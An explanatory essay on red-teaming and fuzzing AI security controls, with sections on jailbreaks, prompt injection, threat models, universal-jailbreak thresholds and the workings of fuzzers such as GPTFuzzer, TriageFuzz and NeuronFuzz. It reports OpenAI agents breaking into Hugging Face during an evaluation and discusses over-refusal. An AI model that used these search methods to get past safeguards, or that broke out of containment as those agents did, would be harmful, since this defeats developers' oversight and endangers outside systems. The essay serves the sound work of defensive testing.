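# Red-teaming and fuzzing the security controls of AI systems

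## Guardrails, red-teaming and fuzzing: the basic ideas

Red-teaming an AI system means trying to make it fail in the way an adversary would want. The usual targets are its guardrails, or controls, which are the mechanisms developers put in and around a model to stop it from producing forbidden content or taking forbidden actions. Some testers spend days typing requests into a chat window by hand. Others write fuzzers, programs that generate and vary large numbers of inputs to find ones that cause a failure. Companies cite the results when they release a model, and governments have written the practice into policy, so it matters what such testing can establish.

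Most of the systems under test are large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and answer requests in words. Developers can also connect a model to tools that let it run code, send email or browse the web. A model that uses such tools to work through a task is called an agent.

### The layers of control

A message to a deployed model usually goes first to an input classifier, a separate and often smaller model that scores the message for signs of forbidden use and can block it before the main model answers. Anthropic describes the safety classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 as AI systems that accompany the model and detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. An output classifier checks the reply in the same way, to catch harmful answers to questions that looked harmless. OpenAI has also added activation classifiers, which work on the numbers inside the model while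 it processes text.

The main model sits between the two filters, and its developer has trained it to decline certain requests. This refusal training is meant to cover requests the filters weren't designed to catch, since the model can take the whole conversation into account. Developers can adjust how strict the model is. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more conservatively for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. A stricter model also declines more legitimate requests, and these errors are called false refusals.

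Agents need controls on their actions as well as on text. A permission check compares each proposed action with what the agent is allowed to do, and sometimes asks a person to approve it. For example, it stops a mail assistant that is only allowed to read messages from deleting them. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that keeps the agent's code away from files and programs outside it. Network limits determine which other machines the agent can reach, if any, so that it cannot send data out or attack someone else's systems. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company uses sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate the work from the physical hardware) for research and training, and cuts the entire cluster off from the internet.

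Refusals and classifiers mainly guard against people who want something forbidden. Permission checks, sandboxes and network limits contain the damage an agent can do, regardless of who, if anyone, is steering it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it now monitors its frontier models in most settings. Detection can also happen after the fact. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* post lists offline detection and the disruption of threats alongside refusals and classifiers.

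Developers stack controls so that one can catch attacks that another misses. If a filter misses one attack in ten, the model's refusals miss one in twenty, and the misses are unrelated, only one attack in two hundred gets past both. But an odd spelling that gets past the filter may well get past the refusal training too, and then the second layer adds much less protection than it would if the misses were unrelated. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the miss rates can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

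### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. For example, a museum might tell its chatbot guide never to reveal the answer to the children's treasure hunt. The guide refuses when a visitor asks for the answer directly, but gives it away when the visitor asks for a bedtime story about a girl who wins the hunt. Kumari's newspaper introduction to the subject, *Explained*, describes jailbreaks that use role-play like this, disguised wording, or conversations that drift from ordinary questions towards the forbidden one. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain, and it worries developers far more than a trick that works once.

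In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an AI system will read, to make the system act against its user's interests. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe from a web page. The page's author has added a line, in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to recommend one brand of flour. The assistant includes the advertisement in its summary, and the user may never notice.

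In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while in a prompt injection the user is the victim and the attacker may never use the system. Testers can therefore type jailbreak attempts into the chat box, but they have to plant injections in web pages, emails and files, then give the agent a harmless task that leads it to read them. Injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. An attacker can also combine the two methods, since hidden text can use the same disguises as a jailbreaking user.

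### Where the testing practice comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set red teams to work on classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired similar groups, called "tiger teams".

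Fuzzing began after rain on a dial-up line added stray characters to what a computer scientist was typing, and he was surprised to see them crash basic programs. Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin set the problem as a class project in the autumn of 1988, and the results appeared in a journal in 1990. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed streams of random characters to 88 standard programs on seven versions of the Unix operating system. On the six versions they tested widely, the share of programs that crashed or hung ranged from 24.5% (12 of 49) to 33.3% (25 of 75). These were editors, compilers and mail programs in daily use, and some of the Unix versions had gone through commercial product testing. One of the bugs came from the same programming practice that had created a security hole that the Internet worm, a self-spreading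 program, exploited in 1988.

The result was striking because the method required so little. The generator used no information about the programs it was testing. Miller and his co-authors presented the method as a low-effort complement to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program is correct, which was too laborious to apply to a whole operating system.

Machine learning research contributed a more directed kind of search. From 2013 on, researchers found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph with high confidence by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. They computed these altered images, known as adversarial examples, from the classifier's internals, looking for the smallest changes that would mislead it most. Random noise of the same size usually doesn't have this effect. Tools that attack language models draw on both traditions, and a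 later section explains how a modern fuzzer searches.

These strands came together after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever, and a US executive order (since revoked) had defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues found both the definition and the practice unclear. The six published exercises they compared differed widely in their goals, the access testers had and what the organisers disclosed. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour that testers found. They argue that treating red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries verges on "security theater".

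Majumdar and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint. They argue that red-teaming began as a way to question assumptions, starting with whether to build a system at all, and that AI companies have reduced it to looking for flaws in finished models. They have a point, since attacking the museum's guide can't show whether the museum needed one. But a broad exercise in critical thinking is hard for outsiders to check. Testing a stated claim against a stated adversary is narrower, and it partly fixes the vagueness that Feffer and colleagues object to.

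### What a test can refute

The logic of such testing comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he pointed out that no amount of experience can verify a universal statement, but a single genuine counterexample refutes it. "The guide never reveals the treasure-hunt answer" is a universal statement because it covers every message that anyone could send. One transcript in which the guide reveals the answer shows that the statement is false, but ten thousand transcripts in which it declines don't show that the statement is true, because the guide might reveal the answer to the next message.

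Dijkstra (1970) made the same point about software in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he argued that testing can show that bugs are present but can never show that none remain. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Language allows far more inputs, since a twenty-word message drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand words could take 10⁸⁰ forms.

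Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. This is partly possible for AI controls. A permission check is ordinary code, so an engineer can read it and sometimes prove things about it. Nobody has a comparable proof that a trained neural network will refuse every forbidden request, so developers rely mostly on testing for refusals and classifiers. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The statement is about alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the same reasoning applies to security controls.

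Popper noted that refutation is simple in logic but not in practice, where an apparent counterexample may be an error of observation. For example, the museum's guide might confidently invent a wrong answer to the treasure hunt, and a hasty tester would count that as a leak. Popper's remedy was that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", which applies to developers as well as testers. If developers decide only after seeing an embarrassing transcript that such output never counted, they save the claim from refutation by making it empty.

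Passing tests is still worth something, but how much depends on how severe the tests are, a concept developed by the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) writes that a claim has not passed a severe test if little or nothing has been done to refute it. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, Mayo (2025) defines severity as the probability that the test would have found the flaw if the flaw were there. Many AI red-teaming tests are weak in this sense. Feffer and colleagues noticed that crowdsourced testers with limited time kept returning to areas where harmful output was easy to get, so harder areas might go completely untested. Finding no failures in those harder areas would be very weak evidence that the system is safe there.

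The claim that a control "never" fails is also false from the start for most AI controls. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a request that fails once can succeed when repeated, and defences that look solid often fail once an attacker tailors the attack to them (a later section has the evidence). Since nobody believes the claim, one more counterexample teaches little. Claims about how often a control fails, and how much effort it takes to make it fail, are more useful.

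These claims respond to evidence in different ways. A single success in 500 tries does not refute the claim that fewer than one attack attempt in a thousand succeeds, but twenty successes in a thousand would be strong evidence against it. Both successful and failed attacks count by degree here, and a separate section covers the statistics. Popper's asymmetry can apply again when the claim is about cost. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by more than a hundredfold, and that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a cheaper one later would not make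 that report of a search false, but it would refute the universal claim that no cheaper universal jailbreak exists.

Failures also differ in how much they matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four criteria, including how much capability the attacker gains beyond what other tools already offer and how easy the method is to find. A jailbreak that adds no capability scores zero on that criterion, even though it has defeated the control.

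### The parts of a harness

A falsification harness is software that puts a security claim in testable form and searches for cases that refute it. It has six parts, in a fixed order because each depends on the ones before it. Miller's study had all six, though he and his co-authors did not describe it in these terms. The table compares Miller's study with a test of the imaginary museum guide.

| Part | Its job | Miller and colleagues | The museum guide |
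|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Says what should never happen, or how rarely | Basic programs should not crash or hang on strange input | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations give away the answer |
| Input generator | Produces the test cases | A program that emits random characters, up to 100,000 at a time | A program that rewords requests for the answer |
| Target system | The thing under test, in a known version | 88 programs on seven versions of Unix | The guide with its filters on, as visitors meet it |
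| Judge | Decides whether a case defeated the control | A script that looks for the file a crashing program leaves behind, plus a check for endless loops | A search of each reply for the answer, with a person to catch hints |
| Record | Keeps what others need to check or repeat the test | The offending input and the crash file | Every message, reply and verdict |
| Inference | Says what the results imply for the claim | The share of programs that failed, and the coding errors responsible | Whether the number of leaks is compatible with 1 in 1,000 |

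Two of these parts are much harder to build for AI than they were for Unix. Miller's judge was deliberately simple: a program failed if it crashed or hung, and passed otherwise. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* notes that a program did not have to respond sensibly to pass. A chatbot that gives away a secret leaves no crash file, so somebody has to define what counts as a leak, and a person, a rule or another model has to recognise one.

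Testing a language model also requires a more detailed record than testing an ordinary program. Miller's generator could start from a fixed seed, a number that makes a random sequence repeatable, so anyone could send the same characters to the same program again. But a language model can refuse a message the first time and give the forbidden answer the fifth time it is sent. So testers have to record the message, how many times they sent it, to which version of the system, and how often it worked.

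## Stating what a control is supposed to withstand

No test can refute the claim "the filter is robust". If a tester gets a forbidden answer past the filter, the developer can reply that no real attacker would work so hard, that the tester had access outsiders lack, or that the answer was too vague to help anyone. Any of these replies might be fair, so a testable claim has to specify in advance who the attacker is, what they can see and change, what resources they have, what counts as success, and how many legitimate requests the control may wrongly block.

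This section and later ones use an imaginary office assistant as an example. A company gives its staff an AI agent that reads files on the shared drive and sends email from the user's account. The company's one rule for the agent is that no file leaves the company without the user's approval. A permission check holds outgoing files until the user approves them, and the model is trained to ignore instructions it finds in documents. Staff can easily follow the rule, but a tester can't do much with it yet because it doesn't specify whom the controls have to withstand.

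### The attacker, their access and their budget

In security engineering, a threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and how much they can spend.

The attacks a control faces depend heavily on how much access the attacker has. Some attackers have the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which anyone can get if the developer publishes them. These attackers can compute which change to a message would push the model furthest towards complying, much as researchers compute adversarial images. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing, or run it without the developer's filters. An attacker with less access might see only scores, such as a filter's estimate that a message is 90% likely to be harmful. If rewording the message lowers the estimate to 70%, the attacker knows they are getting closer, even though the filter blocked both versions.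 Most users of commercial models see only an answer or a refusal. They can still search by trial and error, but they learn less from each attempt.

An attacker with the model's weights can do anything that an attacker with only its outputs can. A control that withstands attackers with the weights should therefore withstand those without them, given the same budget, but the reverse doesn't hold. An attack developed using the weights doesn't refute a claim that the control withstands chat users, unless the same text also works in the chat window.

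Attackers also differ in which parts of the input they can write. The full report on FAR.AI's tests, *AI Security Leaderboard* by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), lists several parts besides the user's message. These include the standing instructions that take priority over the user's, the results that tools return, and the earlier turns of the conversation, where an attacker can fabricate the model's replies.

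The budget limits how long an attacker can keep trying. Timm and colleagues modelled an attacker with a small budget, who sends prepared text and never adjusts it based on the model's replies. They built 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques, most of them publicly known, and excluded methods that search against the live model because those cost far more. Claude Fable 5's strong result therefore doesn't show how well it would withstand an attacker who learns from each refusal.

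A claim that a control has no universal jailbreak means little unless we know who tried to find one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounty programme in which testers could earn up to $35,000 for breaking one version of Anthropic's filters. No participant found a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

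### What counts as success

Testers also mean different things by beating a control. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists four possibilities: the model violates a policy, fails to refuse, gives useful help towards a forbidden goal, or demonstrably completes the task. A chatbot that gives confident but wrong instructions for picking a lock has failed to refuse, but it hasn't given useful help. Usefulness makes little sense as a test for harassment, where the text itself can be the harm.

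The choice affects what a result means. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) use *BioTIER*, a set of 542 biology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They record whether a model answers but not whether the answer is right, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on the information an attacker could get.

Anyone who includes a percentage in a claim also has to say what it counts. Suppose an attack works one time in ten on every forbidden request. If testers try each request once, they will report a success rate of about 10%. If they try each request ten times and count it as a success when any attempt works, they will report about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), provided the attempts are independent. The rate also depends on how testers average the results. If an attack succeeds on 9 of 90 cyber requests and 9 of 10 biology requests, it has worked on 18% of all requests, but the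 average of the two categories' rates is 50%.

### Where to set the bar for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI and Anthropic both test for universal jailbreaks, and both grade answers with a rubric that lists the information a harmful answer to each question would contain. They differ on how good an answer has to be and how many questions the jailbreak has to work on.

| | FAR.AI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
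| Questions | 72 in each of five domains | 8, all on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| An answer counts if | it scores at least 0.75 out of 1 for compliance and for relevance, and contains at least half of the rubric's harmful items | it earns at least half the rubric score of a model without safeguards |
| A method is universal if | it succeeds on at least 75% of a domain's questions | it succeeds on all 8 |

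FAR.AI set a high threshold of 75% partly because its outside experts disagreed about whether some of the chemistry and explosives questions were clearly harmful, and a method can't reach 75% by succeeding on a few doubtful questions. Each domain's questions are split evenly between technical requests and plainly malicious ones, so a method that succeeds on every question of one kind must still succeed on half of the other kind.

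Timm and colleagues state the threshold for a universal method in two slightly different ways. The threshold is more than 75% of questions in their results section and at least 75% in their methodology. Since 75% of 72 questions is exactly 54, a method that works on 54 questions is universal only under the methodology's definition.

Anthropic also has a lower category, "high-risk vulnerability", for attacks that answer more than five of the eight questions. Six out of eight is 75%, so by the fraction alone, FAR.AI's methodology would count such an attack as universal. This difference determines whether red-teamers found a universal attack on the newest filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested, because one attack met the high-risk bar and none answered all eight questions. An earlier Anthropic definition required answers to only a majority of the questions, so five would have been enough.

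The result also depends on how often a model must refuse a question for it to count as refused. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models each of their questions ten times. Every model refused the same 10 of the 398 risky questions at least seven times out of ten. If the threshold is ten refusals out of ten, the number falls to 4.

Anthropic's pass mark also varies with the model. To count, an answer must cover half as many rubric items as the unprotected model does, so it needs 8 if that model covers 16 but only 3 if it covers 6. This is a sensible way to measure how much the safeguards hold back, but a poor way to compare the danger of two models, because half of what a strong model can provide may help an attacker more than everything a weak one can. FAR.AI's fixed rubrics suit that comparison better, although Timm and colleagues did not directly check whether the answers were accurate or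 how much they would help someone.

I see no single correct bar.

What a control must withstand depends on what the attacker needs. An attack that works on a single question is enough for someone with laboratory training who is missing one step. A novice needs help at every stage, so an attack that fails on two questions in eight may leave them stuck. Developers could avoid much of the argument over whether a control has failed by publishing how many questions each attack got the model to answer, and how well, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

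### A ceiling on false refusals

A filter that blocks every message withstands every jailbreak, so a claim about resistance also needs a limit on false refusals. Anthropic tuned its filters to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot logs. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the newest version flagged 0.05% of queries.

Such averages include everyone who never asks about biology, so a biologist may get far more refusals. In Marshall and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the risky questions, refusing 96.4% of them, but it answered only 76.3% of the 144 questions it should have answered. Some of those 144 are deliberately borderline, so the figure overstates the problem for everyday biology questions. The trade-off can improve. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro increased its refusals of risky questions from 45.5%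 to 73.5% while still answering nearly as many of the permitted ones.

The ceiling should therefore specify which users it protects. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology research tasks, found that refusal rates varied widely between developers and concluded that developers do not agree on how much research value to give up for safety. It also argued against applying the same standard to a consumer assistant open to anyone and a platform for verified life scientists.

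### GovAI's proposals for a common standard

Developers now make most of these choices for themselves, which makes their claims hard to compare. GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance, took up the problem in 2026 for one area of risk. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the lack of any agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how they should strengthen as models improve. It recommends that developers:

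1. report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the rate at which they block harmless prompts;
2. report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do;
3. assess the safeguards for each major deployment, since one model may carry different safeguards on different platforms;
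4. specify how the requirements tighten as a model gives more help with biological misuse, even within one capability tier;
5. report how they reassess and update safeguards when new findings emerge;
6. set up trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable;
7. add compensating oversight wherever those programmes relax the model's restrictions.

The list should include the model's performance after a bypass, because a jailbreak can make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Developers shouldn't rely on this loss, since Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

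GovAI also points out that today's evaluations mostly test model-level safeguards and leave out parts of the system such as access controls and monitoring after release. Its recommendations don't close this gap, but the report sets out questions for evaluating the whole system. It also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would help evaluators judge whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against different kinds of attacker. Judging safeguards against particular kinds of attacker is the right idea, but GovAI calls the framework preliminary, and the report has not had formal peer review.

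The measurements that such levels would need are also unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards, because measuring their resistance to new attacks is still a subject of research. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI institute (UK AISI), offers some help with method. It proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan and comes with a template for developers.

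Without a standard, decisions can be improvised. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, government officials improvised their response when Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public amid fears that people could get around its safeguards. A standard would also expose the weakest models, which matters because attackers can switch to them. In a test by Marshall and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky questions. But the researchers warn that if every developer takes the same approach, all of them may have the same blind spots.

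### The office assistant's claim in full

The company worries about prompt injection, so the attacker in its claim is an outsider and not the assistant's user. With invented but plausible numbers, the claim could read:

> The attacker is outside the company and wants a copy of an internal file. They can email the user and share documents with them, but have no account on the company's systems. They know which assistant the company uses and can practise on their own copy, where they see only its outputs. They spend up to 40 hours and $2,000 preparing, then plant their best text where the assistant will read it during an ordinary task. A file leaves the company without the user's approval in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tasks. With the same settings, the controls wrongly block fewer than 1 in 100 legitimate tasks.

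A file "leaves" when anyone outside the company receives the file itself, a link that opens it, or at least twenty consecutive words from it. "Approval" means that the user has confirmed that file and that recipient. A general instruction such as "deal with my inbox" doesn't count, and neither does a confirmation the assistant gives on the user's behalf.

These definitions affect the verdict as much as the numbers do. If the assistant emails an outsider the price from a confidential contract, it has revealed fewer than twenty words, so the claim still holds. A company that cares about its prices would have to count the release of any confidential figure as a leak, and should then expect its controls to fail more often. The claim also doesn't cover an employee who wants to leak a file, since they can approve the email themselves.

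## How a fuzzer searches for inputs that defeat a guardrail

The claim about the office assistant covers every document an outsider could plant, far more than anyone could write by hand, so testers use fuzzers. Miller's fuzzer generated each batch of characters without using earlier results, but most modern fuzzers use each result to decide what to try next. This works well on ordinary software, though much of the information they rely on is missing when the target is a language model.

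### Fuzzing ordinary software

Suppose a program that opens picture files crashes only when a file begins with four particular characters. Each character can take 256 values, so a random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of causing the crash. But the program compares the characters one at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A fuzzer that can detect how many characters matched can find them one after another, in at most 1,024 tries (4 × 256).

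Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) exploit this. Coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. The fuzzer works in a loop:

1. The tester fills a pool with a few starting inputs, or seeds, such as small valid picture files.
2. The fuzzer takes a seed and mutates it, for example by flipping some bits or splicing in part of another file.
3. It runs the program on the new file. Counters in the program record which branches the run took, a branch being a point where the code can go one way or another.
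4. It checks the result. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the file as a finding. If the run took a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the file to the pool, even though nothing broke. It discards the other files.
5. It selects the next seed, favouring those that reached new code, and returns to step 2.

A file with the right first character doesn't crash the program, but it reaches the second comparison, so the fuzzer keeps the file and builds on it.

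### What changes with a language model

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted AFL's loop to jailbreaks. Its seeds were 77 jailbreak templates that people had posted online, each with a slot for a forbidden request. The fuzzer rewrote a template, inserted a request and sent the result to the model. If the model complied, the fuzzer added the new template to its pool of seeds.

GPTFuzzer had to replace most parts of the traditional fuzzing loop. Flipping random bits in a sentence usually produces gibberish, so it used ChatGPT to mutate the templates. ChatGPT could write a new template in a similar style, merge two templates, or lengthen, shorten or rephrase one.

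With no crash to detect, the fuzzer also needs a judge to read every reply.

Measuring code coverage doesn't help either, because the code that runs a language model carries out almost the same series of multiplications for every message, whether the model refuses or complies. One test message would exercise nearly all of that code, and coverage would barely rise afterwards. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) state in a follow-up paper, *LLM-Fuzzer*, that their fuzzer has neither code coverage nor crashes to guide it.

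The same message can get different replies from a model. A mutated template may therefore succeed once by luck, and the fuzzer will treat the mutation as an improvement. Researchers often avoid this by making the model choose its most probable next word every time, as Yu and his co-authors did when they measured their starting templates. But deployed models usually don't choose words this way, so testers still need to resend each successful message to the real system.

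The method was effective on the models of its day. Before fuzzing, the best human-written template worked on 99 of 100 forbidden questions put to ChatGPT, but the best one for Meta's Llama-2 worked on only 20. Yu and colleagues report success rates above 90% against both models after fuzzing, even when they started from templates that had failed. They also describe a template that stopped working when OpenAI updated ChatGPT, and a variation on it that worked on both the old and new versions. Blocking a known jailbreak therefore doesn't necessarily block variations on it, which a fuzzer is good at finding.

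### The general loop and the choice of seed

With these changes, the loop looks like this:

```
pool = starting messages
while budget remains:
    seed      = select(pool)
    candidate = mutate(seed)
    reply     = run(target, candidate)
    score     = feedback(candidate, reply)

    if control_failed(reply):
        save candidate, reply and target version
    if score is good enough:
        add candidate to pool
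    update the seed's average score
```

The `select` step has to balance two aims. The fuzzer can exploit seeds that have worked well, or explore seeds it has hardly tried. One common rule, which Yu and colleagues included in both tools, gives every seed a score and picks the highest:

score = r̄ + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the average reward the seed has earned so far, N is the number of rounds the fuzzer has run, and n is the number of those rounds that used this seed. The square root is larger for seeds with fewer tries, and the tester sets c to control how much it adds to the score. Suppose that after 100 rounds, seed A has an average reward of 0.5 from 40 tries and seed B has 0.2 from 2 tries. If c is 1, A scores 0.97 and B scores 1.95, so the fuzzer picks B. If c is 0.1, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.38, so it picks A.

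A fuzzer that reuses successful templates too often produces repetitive inputs. If one template succeeds early, the fuzzer keeps rewriting it and its descendants until most of the pool comes from it. Choosing seeds at random keeps the pool varied, but Yu and colleagues found that it produced weaker templates. As a compromise, they arrange the templates in a family tree. The fuzzer moves down the tree towards the most promising descendants, but sometimes stops early at random and reuses an older template. It also reduces the reward for templates many generations down, which makes it less likely to keep extending the same line.

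Testers can also fix the balance in advance. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) began each test campaign by devoting 40% of its conversations to untried kinds of user behaviour and 45% to variations of cases that had already caused failures. By the last round, the split was 25% and 60%. The remaining 15% always came from unmodified starting material, as a baseline.

None of these methods guarantees variety, because templates from different ancestors can rely on the same weakness. If a fuzzer finds 200 jailbreaks, they could exploit 200 different weaknesses or all exploit the same one. Testers should group the jailbreaks by how they work before counting them.

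### Feedback from replies, scores and activations

A fuzzer improves its guesses only if the feedback distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt. A judge that reads the full reply and returns yes or no often can't tell the two apart. On Llama-2, 47 of the 77 human-written templates failed on all 100 questions. Some may have come close, but the judge gave them all the same result. The fuzzer also has to wait for the model to finish each reply.

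A filter's confidence score is more informative than a block-or-allow decision, because the fuzzer can build on whichever blocked message scored lower. Scoring a message doesn't require a reply from the main model, so each attempt takes little compute. But the main model may still refuse a message that gets past the filter, so the fuzzer has to check its best candidates against the whole system.

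An attacker who can't see the target's scores can use scores from another model instead. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer called TriageFuzz that runs a freely available model alongside the target. A small classifier uses the free model's internal values to estimate how strongly a message resembles the ones that models refuse. TriageFuzz devotes more attempts to messages with low estimates. It also uses the free model to find the parts of a message most likely to trigger a refusal, and focuses its rewriting on those parts.

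Borrowing scores from another model only works if different models tend to refuse the same things. Chen and her co-authors found that estimates from different models ranked messages in much the same order, with correlations often close to 0.9. Some of that agreement was easy to get because the test mixed plainly harmful requests with harmless ones. A better reason to trust the borrowed scores is that they reduced the number of queries.

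Testers who have the target's weights can get feedback directly from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a message. In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons (individual units in the network) that respond consistently to harmful requests. Their training data included pairs of messages that used the same jailbreak template, one with a harmful request and one with a harmless one, so that the neurons would track the request and not the template's style. They then combined the neurons' activity into an alarm score between 0 and 1, which is available once the model has read the message and before it starts to reply.

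The alarm score predicts which jailbreaks will work. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, failed attempts averaged 0.94, while successful ones averaged 0.56. Xu and colleagues also sorted 4,000 disguised requests into ten groups by score on each of three models, and the lower-scoring groups had consistently higher success rates.

Because the score comes from a smooth function, the fuzzer can also calculate its gradient, which shows how strongly each word in the message affects the score. NeuronFuzz changes the words with the most influence. To test how much each part of the method contributes, Xu and colleagues ran three versions against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 rounds each. The full method found a working jailbreak for 99% of harmful requests. When the fuzzer kept the score but chose which words to change at random, the figure fell to 21%. With yes/no verdicts in place of the score,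 it was 4%. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing the right words to change, and much less came from ranking the candidates.

A good mutation method can partly make up for poor feedback, so yes/no feedback can achieve more than the 4% suggests. LLM-Fuzzer also relies on yes/no verdicts, and it found jailbreaks for 48% of requests on the same model. It has a language model rewrite whole templates, while the three versions in this comparison swapped a few words at a time.

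### How much the newer fuzzers save

Chen and colleagues counted queries, or messages sent to the target. They tested six open models from 2024, made by Google, Meta and Alibaba, using harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. They compared TriageFuzz with methods including GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP. In both PAIR and TAP, a language model revises its attack after each refusal. On Google's Gemma-7B, TriageFuzz reached a 90% success rate within 18 queries per request, while the best other method needed 62.

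With a limit of 25 queries per request, TriageFuzz succeeded on 88% to 96% of requests, depending on the model. Its lead over the best competing method ranged from 11.5 to 39.5 percentage points, a wider range than the 20–40% given in the paper's abstract. With the same limit, GPTFuzzer succeeded on only 3% of requests to Llama-3-8B. The models tested are all small and at least two years old, so the ranking of the methods is probably more informative than the percentages.

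Xu and colleagues timed each search and counted the replies the target had to write. They used 100 harmful requests and five open models, and the table gives their results for two of the models. GCG and AutoDAN are older methods that use the target's weights to search for wording likely to make it begin its reply by agreeing.

| Target | Method | Requests with a working jailbreak | Replies per success | Seconds per success |
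|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | NeuronFuzz | 100% | 1.0 | 50.7 |
| | LLM-Fuzzer | 97% | 214.7 | 97.7 |
| | GCG | 91% | 1.0 | 621.7 |
| | AutoDAN | 86% | 31.8 | 557.2 |
| | PAIR | 81% | 17.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | NeuronFuzz | 96% | 1.0 | 72.5 |
| | LLM-Fuzzer | 48% | 304.1 | 133.6 |
| | PAIR | 43% | 18.6 | 44.7 |
| | AutoDAN | 19% | 45.2 | 725.2 |
| | GCG | 0% | – | – |

NeuronFuzz needs one reply per success because it asks for a reply only at the end, to confirm the result. But it still runs the model on every candidate to get the alarm score, which can mean 160 messages per request (20 rounds of eight candidates). This removes most of its advantage in running time: it was about as fast as PAIR on Llama and slower on GPT-OSS. GCG also needs only one reply, but it took more than ten minutes per success on Llama.

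The averages also leave out the time spent on failed searches. PAIR took 44.7 seconds per success on GPT-OSS but failed on 57% of the requests. NeuronFuzz's clearest advantage is that it succeeds on more requests against the most resistant models.

Whether to count queries or seconds depends on the threat model. An outsider attacking a commercial service has reason to keep queries low, since the provider limits how many they can send and may suspend an account after repeated failures. A developer testing its own model doesn't face these limits and cares about computing time and money, which can add up. Yu and colleagues, for example, used more than 300 million ChatGPT input and output tokens (words or pieces of words) to develop and test GPTFuzzer.

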